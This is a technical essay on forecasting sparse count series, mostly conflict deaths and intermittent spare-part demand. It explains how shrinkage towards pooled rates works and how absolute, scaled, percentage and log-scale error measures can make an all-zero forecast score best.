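The bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes one author's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives in the same screening programme. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and nobody had yet seen a false positive. A rate of 0 would have made the disorder certain. The rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 put the chance at about 2%, while the paper's own estimate of 1/14,000 put it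 at about 5%. Using the bound for caution would therefore have made a serious disorder look less likely than the estimate did.

### Shrinking towards a pooled rate

The figure of 1/14,000 came from adding 13,000 clean tests to prior knowledge that the authors judged equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 tests. A forecaster can do the same with regions, using the pooled rate across other regions as the prior knowledge. If a region has $k$ non-zero months out of $n$, the pooled rate is $r$, and the forecaster gives that rate the weight of $m$ months, the estimated chance of a non-zero month is

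$$\hat{q} = \frac{k + m r}{n + m} .$$

This estimate is a weighted average of the region's own rate and the pooled rate. Statisticians call it shrinkage because it pulls extreme rates towards the middle. If the pooled rate $r$ is 5% and its weight $m$ is 20 months, then $mr = 1$, and the estimated rate is 1/32 for a region with 12 empty months and 1/140 for a region with 120.

| Empty months observed | 95% upper bound | Shrinkage estimate |
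|---|---|---|
| 0 (region C) | 100% | 5.0% |
| 3 (region B) | 63% | 4.3% |
| 12 (region A) | 22% | 3.1% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

The three regions all had a baseline of 0, but their estimates now differ. The less a forecaster knows about a region, the closer its estimate is to the pooled rate. Region B's estimate is right only if the forecaster counts three observed months, not twelve.

For region C, multiplying the chance of a non-zero month by the average count in such months (12 in the example series) gives an expected count of 0.6 a month, although the median is still 0.

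False zeros introduce a lasting error into this calculation. According to ACLED's *Country/time-period coverage*, its data for Anguilla begin in January 2018. A table that starts in 1997, as ACLED's African records do, and fills every blank with 0 would add 252 months from before that coverage began. For an island with eight years of true zeros since 2018, the estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

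The weight of 20 months is an assumption. It should be larger when regions have similar rates and smaller when they differ a lot, and a forecaster can estimate it from regions with long records. A forecaster who claims no prior knowledge still has to choose a prior. Winkler and colleagues list three standard priors meant to express ignorance, and after 12 empty months these priors give estimates of 7.1%, 3.8% and 0. Two of the three put half their probability on a rate above 50%, which would be absurd for a grid where 99% of cell-months are empty.

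### What clustering does to the bound

Both calculations assume that months are independent, which is badly wrong for conflict data. In the table of empty windows, a year of zeros has a 46% chance in the clustered version of the example and a 7% chance in the independent version. If a region's months are as strongly clustered as in that example, with a correlation of 0.75 between neighbouring months, its long-run share of non-zero months could be as high as 65% and a year of zeros would still have a 5% chance. If the months were independent, that limit would be 22%.

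Over long records, clustering this strong makes 120 months roughly as informative about the long-run share as 30 independent months. The shrinkage estimate after 120 empty months would then be about 1/50 instead of 1/140.

The rule still works for bounding the chance of an onset next month, but one quiet year cannot establish that the region is quiet in general. In a two-state chain, each month that follows an empty month is a new trial of whether an onset occurs. Twelve empty months contain eleven such trials, so the upper bound on next month's chance of an onset is 24%, close to the ordinary answer.

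Clustering across space causes a similar problem. If ten neighbouring districts each record no events for a year, one ceasefire or the loss of one reporter can account for all 120 empty months, so those months are not independent.

### Choosing a fallback

The global rate is the easiest fallback to compute and explain, but it gives every district with no recorded history the same forecast, whether the district is beside a front line or on a quiet island.

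Neighbouring units help here because conflict tends to cluster and spread in space, which is why one of the VIEWS benchmarks uses data from neighbouring cells. But neighbours often share a reporting gap. When ACLED lost its partner in Benin, the three northern departments lost coverage together, so filling in one from another would replace one false zero with another. Pooling over a wider region is a compromise, though choosing the region carefully may help only a little. Mittermaier and colleagues found that separate regional models did slightly worse than one model for all of Africa and the Middle East.

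Covariates, meaning other measured facts about a region such as its population or news coverage, can distinguish between regions with no recorded events. Using them requires a model that was fitted on other regions and still holds in the new one. News coverage, like the event data, depends on journalists, so a place without them has neither articles nor recorded events.

Mueller and colleagues give the best evidence on how well covariates work. Their system summarises more than five million news articles as shares of 15 topics and combines these with each country's history of violence. They tested whether it could predict if armed conflict would start within the next year, defining conflict as at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month. Across all onsets, the system could catch more than half while keeping over 80% of its alarms correct. For onsets after more than 60 months of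 peace, it caught about 20%, and only about 20% of its alarms were correct. These alarms are still informative, because the base rate for such onsets is a few per cent.

A version that used news topics but not past violence did worse than the full system overall. The gap was much smaller for onsets after long peace, and there the news-only version did better when the alarm threshold was very high. Mueller and colleagues explain that the full system relies so heavily on past violence that it will not detect new risk in a peaceful country. Its low forecast for such a country is therefore partly a milder form of spurious zero.

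### False alarms in quiet places

A serious objection to pooling is that it raises the forecast for every quiet region, including those where nothing will ever happen. Suppose 75% of regions never have events and the other 25% behave like the example series, so that the pooled rate is again 5%. After 12 empty months, the correct probability that the next month is non-zero is 0.45% if the active regions follow the independent version and 0.66% if they follow the clustered one. The shrinkage formula gives 3.1%, five to seven times the correct value, because it assumes that rates vary smoothly between regions and that hardly any are zero, while in this example most are zero.

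The remedy is to estimate what share of regions in the pool never have events, and to treat a quiet record as evidence that a region is one of them. The forecast chance of an event then falls quickly without reaching zero. Adding up the forecast chances is a simple check. If all 13,110 cells in Africa and the Middle East got a chance of 1/140 a month, the total would be about 94 non-zero cells. The average month has about fifty, most of them presumably in places with a history of violence.

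Published models have also compared poorly with simple benchmarks where there was little or no violence. Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their models against such benchmarks country by country, and the models were at a disadvantage in countries without violence. They clearly beat the benchmarks among countries with some violence in the year. Mueller and colleagues also forecast the intensity of violence, using the average of the past three months as a benchmark. Where few or no deaths followed, their model's squared error was nearly four times the benchmark's, though both errors were tiny. At medium intensity, it was about half the benchmark's. They attribute the poor result to over-prediction in places that stayed quiet, a consequence of building the model to catch escalations.

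Catching more escalations can mean making many more errors elsewhere. In the same intensity test, which included countries already at war, the news-only version caught 82% of 1,345 escalations and the full system caught 71%. But the news-only version was right in only 52% of the 21,344 cases where the level of violence stayed the same, against 87% for the full system. It therefore caught about 150 more escalations but made about 7,500 more errors, or roughly 50 extra errors for each extra escalation. An analyst who only has to read one more briefing each time might accept that, but a government that has to move troops or evacuate staff could not.

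## Why absolute error rewards a forecast of zero

Whether catching one more escalation justifies fifty more errors depends on how much harm each error does. Forecasters usually make this judgment when they choose an error measure, often without noticing. On sparse series, that choice can determine in advance which forecast scores best.

The optimal point forecast is the single number that minimises the expected value of a given error measure under a given probability distribution. If $Y$ is the outcome, $x$ the forecast and $S(x, Y)$ the error measure, it is

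$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \mathbb{E}\,[S(x, Y)] .$$

Two forecasters who agree on every probability should therefore give different numbers if they are scored with different error measures. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a measure consistent for the mean if no forecast has a lower expected error than the mean, whatever the distribution. Consistency for the median is defined the same way. If a contest asks for means but scores them with a measure that is consistent for the median, entrants who submit means can lose to entrants who submit medians.

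Gneiting demonstrates this with 100,000 simulated days of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows the process and forecasts the true mean for each day, while a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. The pessimist has the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and a percentage error about eighteen times smaller. The statistician has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. Forecasting the median, which is optimal for absolute error, would lower the statistician's absolute error to 0.86. These prices are never exactly zero, so skewness alone can cause the problem.

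### The mean and the median

For squared error, the expected value splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(Y - x)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu - x)^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the outcome and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The forecast affects only the second part, which is zero when $x = \mu$.

For absolute error, suppose the forecaster raises the forecast from $x$ to $x + \delta$, and no possible outcome lies between the two. The error grows by $\delta$ if the outcome is $x$ or less and shrinks by $\delta$ if it is more. The expected change is

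$$\delta \, [\,P(Y \le x) - P(Y > x)\,] .$$

Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error until half of the probability lies at or below the forecast, which is the median. A count can't be below 0, so at $x = 0$ the probability at or below the forecast is the share of zeros. Once that share exceeds one half, any increase from 0 raises the expected error.

The size of the non-zero counts does not affect this result. If the 50s in the example series were 5,000s, the mean would be 200.4, but 0 would still have the lowest expected absolute error.

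An all-zero forecast has an expected absolute error equal to the true mean, $\mu$, because each error equals the count. If $\pi$ is the share of zeros and every non-zero count is above the mean, a forecast of $\mu$ has an expected absolute error of $2\pi\mu$. For a region that is empty in 99% of months and averages less than one event a month, forecasting the mean therefore gives 1.98 times the expected error of forecasting zero.

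A forecast of zero can minimise absolute error even when a series isn't volatile. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) gives three Poisson series with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. The third has twelve times as many events as the first on average, but the forecast that minimises expected absolute error is 0 for all three, because a Poisson distribution has a median of 0 whenever its mean is below about 0.69.

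### Scores on the example series

The table gives the expected errors for one-month-ahead forecasts of the example series. The last two rows assume a forecaster who knows every probability exactly and reports the mean or the median of the distribution for the coming month.

| Forecast | Absolute error, independent | Squared error, independent | Absolute error, clustered | Squared error, clustered |
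|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero | 2.40 | 101.6 | 2.40 | 101.6 |
| Long-run mean (2.4) | 4.12 | 95.8 | 4.12 | 95.8 |
| Last value | 4.50 | 191.7 | 3.58 | 157.1 |
| True mean given the latest month | 4.12 | 95.8 | 3.50 | 82.9 |
| True median given the latest month | 2.40 | 101.6 | 2.28 | 98.0 |

In the independent version, no forecast has a lower absolute error than the all-zero forecast. In the clustered version, even a forecaster with perfect knowledge lowers the absolute error by only 5%, from 2.40 to 2.28. If that forecaster reports means instead, the absolute error is 3.50, which is 46% worse than all-zero. A model with a higher absolute error than the all-zero forecast may still have all its probabilities right.

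The true mean has the lowest squared error in both versions, but squared error depends heavily on a few extreme months. In the independent version, the 4% of months with a count of 50 account for 95% of the true mean's squared error. The all-zero forecast's squared error is only $2.4^2 = 5.76$ higher, or about 6%.

A gap that small is easy to miss in a short test. For a month with count $y$, the squared error of a zero forecast exceeds that of 2.4 by $4.8y - 5.76$, so 2.4 scores better only if the test months average more than 1.2. Most single years contain no 50 and average less than this. The all-zero forecast therefore has the lower squared error in about 59% of one-year tests and 37% of two-year tests, even though 2.4 is the correct mean. A one-year test on a hundred independent copies of the series would almost always rank the two forecasts correctly. A test on a hundred regions in conflict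 data would be less reliable, because regions in the same war are not independent.

In practice, forecasters also have to estimate the mean. In the independent version, the average of $w$ past months has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/w)$, which is lower than the all-zero forecast's only if $w$ is at least 17. A twelve-month average has an expected squared error of 103.8, which is higher than the all-zero forecast's even though squared error favours means.

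### Tests on real demand

Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting Intermittent Demand*, believed they were the first to include the all-zero forecast as a benchmark. They compared it with a twelve-month moving average, exponential smoothing (which gives recent months more weight), Croston's method and two variants of Croston's method. They used six years of monthly demand for 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts. The average part had one demand a year, for 16 units.

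The all-zero forecast had the lowest mean absolute error, at 1.58, compared with 2.90 to 4.21 for the other methods. It also had the lowest root mean squared error, at 5.86, compared with 6.00 to 6.78.

Teunter and Duncan explain the result with a part that has no demand in nine months out of ten and a demand of 10 in the tenth. The correct mean is 1, and its absolute error is 1.8, compared with 1.0 for a zero forecast. They add that the same argument applies less strongly to squared error, but in their example the correct mean has the lower squared error, 9 compared with 10 for zero. The zero forecast's narrow win on squared error in their results probably comes from estimation noise instead. Their moving average used twelve months, and their smoothing constant of 0.15 produces about as much noise as a twelve-month average. Both settings would also lose to an all-zero forecast on the example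 series.

A recent test on sparser data had a similar result. Mścisz (2026), in *Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series*, forecast weekly shipments of 1,200 products from a label manufacturer, where 91% of the weekly values were zero. Averaged over three 13-week test windows, the all-zero forecast scored best on all four weekly measures. The best real competitor, a decision-tree method called LightGBM trained on all the products together, beat it on only one measure in one window.

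The second-ranked model on the main measure was a neural network that had failed to learn anything. In the first window, it forecast between 12.5 and 12.7 units a week for every product, regardless of how much the product shipped. The average was about 1,428 units a week. The network outranked LightGBM because its forecasts were close to zero, so anyone choosing between the two by rank alone would have picked the network.

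The main measure in that test favors zero even though it uses squared errors, because it takes a square root for each product before averaging across products. At least 70% of the products had no shipments in any given test window. For a constant forecast on such a product, the root mean squared error equals the forecast, so the penalty grows in proportion to the forecast, as it does with absolute error. Averaging the squared errors across all products before taking the root avoids this.

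The ranking changed when Mścisz added up each product's 13 weeks and compared the totals. LightGBM's total absolute error was 77% of total demand, against 100% for the all-zero forecast, and the other methods all averaged more than 100%. Weekly scores count a timing error twice. If a model forecasts an order of 100 units one week too early, it has an error of 100 in that week and another 100 in the week the order arrives, whereas a zero forecast has only the second error. The total is the more useful test for a manufacturer that plans production by the quarter.

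### Scoring against the underlying mean

Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*, propose keeping the familiar error formulas but replacing the observed count with the mean of the process that generated it. The error in month $t$ is then $\mu_t - \hat{y}_t$. In the independent example series, a forecast of the true mean would have an error of 0, and the all-zero forecast would have an error of 2.4.

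One study tests error measures against a ranking it takes as an axiom, with a corrected version of Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and an all-zero forecast last. In a simulation with demand in 20% of months and highly variable sizes, mean absolute error ranked the all-zero forecast first, at 0.77, followed by Croston at 1.23 and smoothing at 1.26. The mean-based version of the measure gave the assumed ranking, with errors of 0.21 for Croston, 0.44 for smoothing and 0.77 for all-zero.

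The axiom makes the argument partly circular, since a measure counts as reliable if it favours the method that practitioners already prefer. The axiom also leads to a questionable failure for squared error when demand comes in streaks. In that simulation, a month with demand is followed by another with probability 0.7, so the latest month helps predict the next. Exponential smoothing responds to the latest month, and it had a lower squared error than Croston's method, 0.245 against 0.264. That ranking seems correct, but it counts as a mistake under the axiom.

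The mean-based measures gave the expected ranking there because Prestwich and colleagues used the average of the whole series as $\mu_t$. On clustered data, using that average can be seriously misleading. In the clustered example series, the correct means are 0.6 after an empty month and 9.6 after a non-zero one. Used as forecasts, they have an average absolute error of 2.88 against the long-run mean of 2.4, which is worse than the all-zero forecast's 2.40. The measure would need the mean given the latest month, which is what the forecast is meant to estimate.

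Real data add a further difficulty because the underlying mean can't be observed. Prestwich and colleagues had 24 months of demand for 8,727 spare parts from an Irish inventory company. At first, smoothing often scored better than Croston on the mean-based measures. They traced this to parts whose demand differed greatly between the two years, and removed every part whose average changed more than threefold, which left 2,202. A single large order can cause such a change in a sparse series, so the filter probably removed many of the most volatile parts.

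In the remaining data, all-zero had 62% of the last-value forecast's absolute error, and the best version of Croston had 97%. When error was measured against the estimated mean instead, Croston had 12% and all-zero had 72%. The estimated mean used all 24 months, including the first year, which also supplied the starting values for Croston and smoothing. This overlap favours both methods over all-zero.

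### Judging by stock and service

Teunter and Duncan conclude instead that a warehouse forecast should be judged by its results in the warehouse. They used four years of data to set stock levels and the last two to check how often the stock was sufficient. For each part, the rule was to order enough to bring stock up to the expected demand during the lead time (the wait for a delivery) plus a safety margin based on past forecast errors.

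Here the all-zero forecast came last, behind the moving average and exponential smoothing. Croston's method and its variants came closest to the target service levels, which were all above 90%, but every method fell short. One reason, Teunter and Duncan found, was that the methods treated the first month of each lead time as an average month. A demand triggers each order, so every lead time begins with a demand. Per-period errors could not have revealed this mistake, and correcting it improved the results considerably.

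A zero forecast doesn't lead to an empty shelf under this rule, because its large past errors create a large safety margin. Suppose demand follows the independent example series and a delivery takes nine months, the average for the Air Force parts. For a 95% target, and without the correction for the first month, the rule gives

$$9 \times 2.4 + 1.645 \times 9.79 \times \sqrt{9} \approx 70, \qquad 0 + 1.645 \times 10.08 \times \sqrt{9} \approx 50 ,$$

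where the first figure uses the true mean, the second uses a forecast of zero, and 9.79 and 10.08 are the roots of their mean squared errors. A stock of 70 covers nine ordinary months of demand with probability 95%, and a stock of 50 does so with probability 75%. The zero forecast, which wins easily on absolute error, leaves the storekeeper short five times as often.

The safety margin may also explain the most surprising finding in favour of zero. Chatfield and Hayya (2007), in *All-zero forecasts for lumpy demand*, compared five forecasting methods in a factorial experiment. They tested every combination of their settings for demand lumpiness, demand variability, and the costs of ordering, holding stock and running out, and recorded three measures of forecast error and two of inventory cost.

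All-zero forecasts gave the lowest cost when demand was very lumpy, and also at medium lumpiness if running out cost much more than holding stock. This would make no sense if a zero forecast meant zero stock, because shortages should then make it expensive. It is more plausible if the stock rule compensated for the forecast, in which case the rule partly explains the low cost. According to Prestwich and colleagues, all-zero forecasts in that experiment beat both exponential smoothing and Croston's method on lumpy demand under a modified percentage error, but lost under squared error. The method with the lowest forecast error did not always have the lowest cost.

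The two studies are compatible, because a method can miss a service target and still keep costs low if stock is expensive. They show that an inventory test evaluates a forecast together with a particular stock rule and set of costs, so the result may not hold for another warehouse. For conflict forecasts, there is rarely an agreed measure of how serious each kind of mistake is.

### When zero is the right answer

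Some users do need the median. Absolute error weights a unit of excess and a unit of shortage equally, and if both are equally bad for the user's decision, zero is the right forecast for a series that is mostly zeros.

With unequal costs, the answer depends on their ratio. Suppose each unit short costs $b$ and each unit left over costs $h$. The cheapest amount to prepare is the smallest $x$ for which

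$$P(Y \le x) \ge \frac{b}{b + h} .$$

In the independent example series, 80% of months have a count of 0, 90% have at most 1, and 96% have at most 5. Preparing nothing is therefore best as long as a shortage costs no more than four times as much as an excess. The best amount is 1 if a shortage costs between four and nine times as much, 5 if it costs between nine and 24 times as much, and 50 if it costs more than that.

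A baker who throws away unsold cakes might well be below the first threshold. A storekeeper whose leftover parts stay usable pays only for storage, so $h$ is small and zero is seldom best. A relief agency that could save lives by stocking supplies in advance is presumably also far above that threshold.

The sum of several series' medians also need not equal the median of their total. For a hundred independent copies of the example series, each median is 0, so the medians sum to 0. The expected total is 240 events, and the chance that the total is 0 is about 2 in 10 billion. An agency that planned a national budget by adding the medians of regions like these would budget for no events.

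### One forecast for each measure

Gneiting recommends that organisers either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and score forecasts with a measure consistent for that quantity. Many evaluations do neither and report several measures for the same forecasts. Li, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, cite Kolassa's commentary *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020) for the view that this is a mistake, because no single forecast can be best under every measure. Log-scale errors and TADDA, a score that accounts for the direction of change, each have their own optimal forecast.

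The error measure used to train a model matters for the same reason. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes papers that compare methods by mean absolute error when only the proposed method was trained to minimise it and the others were trained to minimise squared error. On a sparse series, the proposed method would learn to forecast values near zero and could score best for that reason alone.

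*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical comparison in which the error measures differed only slightly in how they ranked methods on average. One would expect this for series whose mean and median are close together, but they are not close in the Air Force parts, the label shipments or conflict deaths.

Kolassa recommends using squared error for point forecasts, and reporting bias whenever absolute error is reported. Bias is the average forecast minus the average outcome. The all-zero forecast has the lowest absolute error on the example series, which hides the fact that it misses every event. Its bias, however, is −2.4. Kolassa prefers forecasts of the whole distribution, because two distributions can both have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0 even though one is 34 times as likely to produce a count above 3.

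### Percentage and scaled errors

Absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the actual count, is popular in business. Between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three surveys that Gneiting cites. It is undefined when the count is zero. Prestwich and colleagues note that many commercial packages report an average anyway by leaving out the periods with no demand. That removes 80% of the months in the example series, including every month in which a positive forecast was a false alarm.

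Several alternatives produce a number more often, but they also favour zero. The table shows their long-run values for the independent example series.

| Measure | All-zero | True mean | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage error, non-zero months only | 100% | 105% | 206% |
| Symmetric percentage error, counting 0/0 as 0 | 40% | 180% | 68% |
| Weighted percentage error | 100% | 172% | 187% |
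| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A constant forecast of 1 would have an error of 44% on the first measure, lower than any of these. Dividing by the count gives errors on small counts a lot of weight, so the best forecast is close to the smallest counts.

Symmetric percentage error divides the error by the average of the forecast and the actual count. In a month with a count of zero, any positive forecast gets the maximum error of 200%, whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. A forecast of 0 in such a month gives 0/0, so most of the score depends on how the software handles that case.

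Weighted percentage error divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the actual counts. An all-zero forecast scores 100%, and the measure is undefined only if every count in the test period is zero. When Mścisz calculated it separately for each product, this condition excluded at least 70% of the products, and more than 84% in the last window. A model is most likely to forecast too much on these products. Mścisz kept them in by replacing the test demand in the denominator with each product's demand in the training period.

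Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE because the measures in common use could be infinite or undefined in ordinary situations. It divides the mean absolute error by the average month-to-month change in the training data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean absolute error in the test period}}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} |y_i - y_{i-1}|} .$$

MASE can handle zeros in the test period, but its denominator is zero if all $n$ training values are the same. In the clustered example series, 25% of two-year training records contain only zeros. MASE is undefined for these series, where an onset would be the most important event to predict.

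MASE divides a forecast's absolute error by the average one-step error of a last-value forecast in the training period. Where MASE is defined, this denominator is the same for every forecast of a given series, so MASE ranks forecasts exactly as absolute error does. The all-zero forecast gets 0.53 without using any data, and it got 0.14 in Mścisz's test, although readers often take a value below 1 as a sign of skill.

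Scaling also changes how much each series contributes to an overall average. If a region has a single event in 24 months of training data, and it falls in neither the first nor the last month, the average absolute monthly change is 2/23. A forecast of 0 for the next month then has a scaled error of 575 if the count is 50. If the one non-zero training month had instead been a 50, the same forecast and outcome would give a scaled error of 11.5. In an average across a thousand regions, the error of 575 would add 0.575, which is more than the all-zero forecast's expected score on the example series.

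## Log-scale error and the added constant

Scaled errors can still let one region or one month dominate an average. Analysts who want to limit the effect of large counts often compare logarithms instead. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so they usually add 1 to every count first. For a forecast $x$ and a count $y$, the two common measures are

$$\text{absolute log error} = |\ln(1+x) - \ln(1+y)|, \qquad \text{squared log error} = \left(\ln(1+x) - \ln(1+y)\right)^2 .$$

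A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so log errors depend on the ratio of the forecast to the count. Forecasting 50 when the count is 100 gives an absolute log error of 0.68, and forecasting 500 when it is 1,000 gives 0.69. On raw counts, the second error is ten times the first.

### Why analysts take logarithms

*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), which forecasts conflict from UCDP death counts alone, gives two reasons for using logarithms. Logarithms reduce the effect of extreme outliers, and a rise from 0 to 100 deaths may be a more important signal than a rise from 1,000 to 1,100. On the log scale, these rises are 4.6 and 0.10.

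*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* calculates errors on raw counts, and its grid forecasts show how much outliers can matter. The root mean squared errors of four models range from 5.0 to 11.3 in the first test month, August 2024, but all four are between 49 and 52 in February 2025. A single cell with about 5,700 unpredicted deaths could produce an error of 50 over 13,110 cells, so the February errors may depend very little on the forecasts for the other cells. On the log scale, missing those deaths would add only 0.006 to the mean squared error.

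Log errors can also be read as factors. In *Forecasting fatalities* (2022), a VIEWS technical report on models of logged deaths, the simple average of the models had a mean squared log error of 1.08 one month ahead and 2.47 thirty-six months ahead for country-months with deaths. Taking the square root and then the exponential gives typical factors of 2.8 and 4.8. (VIEWS's own figure, a factor of about 8 at 24 months, seems to omit the square root.) Over all country-months, the one-month error was 0.23, a factor of only 1.6, because most country-months had no deaths and were easy to forecast.

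### The best forecast under squared log error

The mean minimises squared error, so the best forecast under squared log error is the one whose logarithm equals the mean of the logarithms:

$$\ln(1+x^*) = \mathbb{E}[\ln(1+Y)] \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}[\ln(1+Y)]\right) - 1 .$$

In the example series, the expected logarithm is $0.1 \ln 2 + 0.06 \ln 6 + 0.04 \ln 51 \approx 0.334$, so the best forecast is $e^{0.334} - 1 \approx 0.40$. The true mean, 2.4, is six times as large. If the 50s were 5,000s, the mean would rise to 200.4, but the best forecast would rise only to 0.68.

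| Forecast | Squared log error, independent | Squared log error, clustered | Absolute log error, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Always 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Last value | 1.49 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Always 2.4 (long-run mean) | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.17 |
| True mean given the latest month | 1.54 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Best for squared log error given the latest month | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

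In the independent version, always forecasting zero, which uses no data, easily beats forecasting the correct mean. Any constant forecast above 0.95 does worse than zero, so the best constant whole-number forecast is 0.

A false alarm adds relatively more to squared error on the log scale than on the raw scale. Raising the forecast from 0 to 2.4 increases the raw squared error by 5.76 in an empty month and reduces it by 234 in a month with a count of 50, so one such month offsets about 40 empty ones. On the log scale, the increase is 1.50 and the reduction is 8.13, so a month with a count of 50 offsets only about five empty ones. The series has twenty empty months for every month with a count of 50, so the higher forecast reduces total error on the raw scale but increases it on the log scale.

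In the clustered version, forecasting the correct mean given the latest month gives an error of 0.83, only slightly better than the 0.86 from forecasting all zeros. A forecaster who knew every probability would get the best score by forecasting 0.09 after an empty month and 2.8 after a non-zero one, although the true means are 0.6 and 9.6.

Forecasting zero still minimizes absolute log error. Taking logarithms keeps the counts in the same order, so the median month still has a count of 0. In the independent version, the all-zero forecast's advantage is larger on the log scale. Forecasting the true mean gives 1.7 times the all-zero forecast's absolute error on raw counts and 3.5 times on the log scale.

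### How the constant changes the result

Adding 1 is a convention, and other constants give different results. With 1, forecasting 0 when the count is 1 gives about the same error as forecasting 50 when the count is 100. With 0.1, the error on the small count is $\ln 11 \approx 2.40$, which is about 3.5 times the error on the large one, or 12 times after squaring. Forecasting 0 when the count is 1 then gives the same error as forecasting 50 when the count is 551.

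| Added constant | Log error, forecast 0 and count 1 | Log error, forecast 50 and count 100 | Best forecast for the example series | All-zero's squared log error as a share of the true mean's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.11 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 106% |

The last two columns use squared log error and the independent version. A small constant heavily penalizes both missed onsets and false alarms. Because empty months are far more common than onsets, the best forecast moves closer to zero. With a large constant, the logarithm is almost linear over the counts in the series, and the results approach those for raw counts. The true mean first beats the all-zero forecast when the constant is about 11.

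Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, found that the constant had a similar effect on how much weight each place had in the average score for COVID-19 forecasts in Europe. The smallest places had the most weight when the constant was 0.001, but the weights closely resembled those on raw counts when it was ten times the median count. Their rule of thumb is that the constant makes little difference to counts more than five times its size.

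By that rule, the constant roughly marks where the scale changes from measuring differences to measuring ratios. An analyst who cares little whether a month has one death or four could defend a constant of 10. Analysts should choose the constant before scoring the forecasts, because in the example series the all-zero forecast scores better with a constant of 10, while the true mean scores better with 11.

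### Converting log forecasts back to counts

A model trained to minimise squared error on log(count + 1) learns to predict the mean of the logarithms. Taking the exponential and subtracting 1 converts its output back into a count, but the result is lower than the mean count. This is because the logarithm flattens as counts rise, so the average of the logarithms is below the logarithm of the average whenever the outcome is uncertain. For a hundred copies of the example series, the converted forecasts add up to about 40 events a month, compared with an expected total of 240.

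The textbook correction assumes that the log counts follow a normal distribution. It adds half their variance before taking the exponential:

$$\exp\left(0.334 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.747\right) - 1 \approx 1.03 .$$

This is still less than half of 2.4, because log counts that are 80% zeros are far from normally distributed. Another correction, smearing, multiplies every forecast (with the 1 still added) by the average exponential of the model's past log errors. With perfect log forecasts in the clustered version, that factor is 1.73. Because the same factor applies everywhere, the corrected forecasts are too high in quiet places (0.89 after an empty month, against a true mean of 0.6) and too low in violent ones (5.6 after a non-zero month, against 9.6).

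VIEWS had a related problem in 2022. Its average of twelve grid-cell models predicted far too few deaths almost everywhere. The team rescaled each country's cells to sum to a separate country forecast. This made the numbers much more plausible but substantially worsened the mean squared log error. Of the four versions the team tried, the unscaled forecast scored best by a slim margin, although the team called it "objectively the worst".

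The team attributes this to the models spreading deaths smoothly over many cells, while real deaths occur in a few, so rescaling mainly raised the forecasts in cells that stayed empty. The team concluded that the score could lead someone to discard a better model for a worse one. It judged which model was better from plots of forecasts against outcomes, which it admits are somewhat subjective. Forecasting deaths in the wrong cells is a real fault, but a relief agency planning for a whole country needs a realistic total, and this score favoured the forecast with the least realistic total.

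Percentages converted from log errors also need careful wording when a constant has been added to the counts. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models overestimate how many students complete degree programmes in AI. Of its 608 actual counts, 209 are zero, so it adds 1 to both the predicted and actual counts before taking the logarithm of their ratio. It converts the average difference in this log ratio between AI and other programmes back to a percentage, and states that the percentage applies to the adjusted ratio, not to the raw numbers of students. The distinction matters for small counts, because a prediction of 2 for an actual count of 1 is 100% too high, but only 50% too high after adding 1 to both.

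### VIEWS's return to raw counts

The earlier VIEWS competition used the change in log deaths as its target, with 1 added to each count before taking the log. For the 2023/24 challenge, Hegre and colleagues returned to raw counts. They called the added 1 arbitrary and noted that the choice makes a difference when the vast majority of cases are zero. They also expected raw counts to favor models that forecast values above zero, but left open reporting some log-scale scores too.

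They are right about the constant, as the example series shows. On raw counts, squared error favors a forecast above zero, but the challenge's main score is the CRPS. The CRPS compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome and equals absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Zero is therefore still the best single-number forecast for the example series under the CRPS.

When forecasts are full distributions, the log scale can reward moving off zero more than the raw scale does. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities of the independent example series has an expected CRPS of 2.25 on raw counts, 6% lower than all-zero, and 0.29 on the log scale, 13% lower. The percentage gain is smaller on raw counts because most of the raw score is unavoidable error from the 50s. The strong pull towards zero under squared log error is therefore a problem with single-number forecasts,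 which the new challenge largely replaced with distributions.

The all-zero forecast was still hard to beat on the grid after the change of scale. Its CRPS averaged 0.45 over 2018 to 2023, and the best of the other four benchmarks had the same score to two decimal places.

With raw counts, extreme months also dominated the scores again. At country level, the last-value benchmark had an average CRPS of 54 over 2018 to 2022, slightly better than the all-zero forecast's 57.5. Its score of 679 in 2023 raised its six-year average to 158, far worse than the all-zero forecast's 57.

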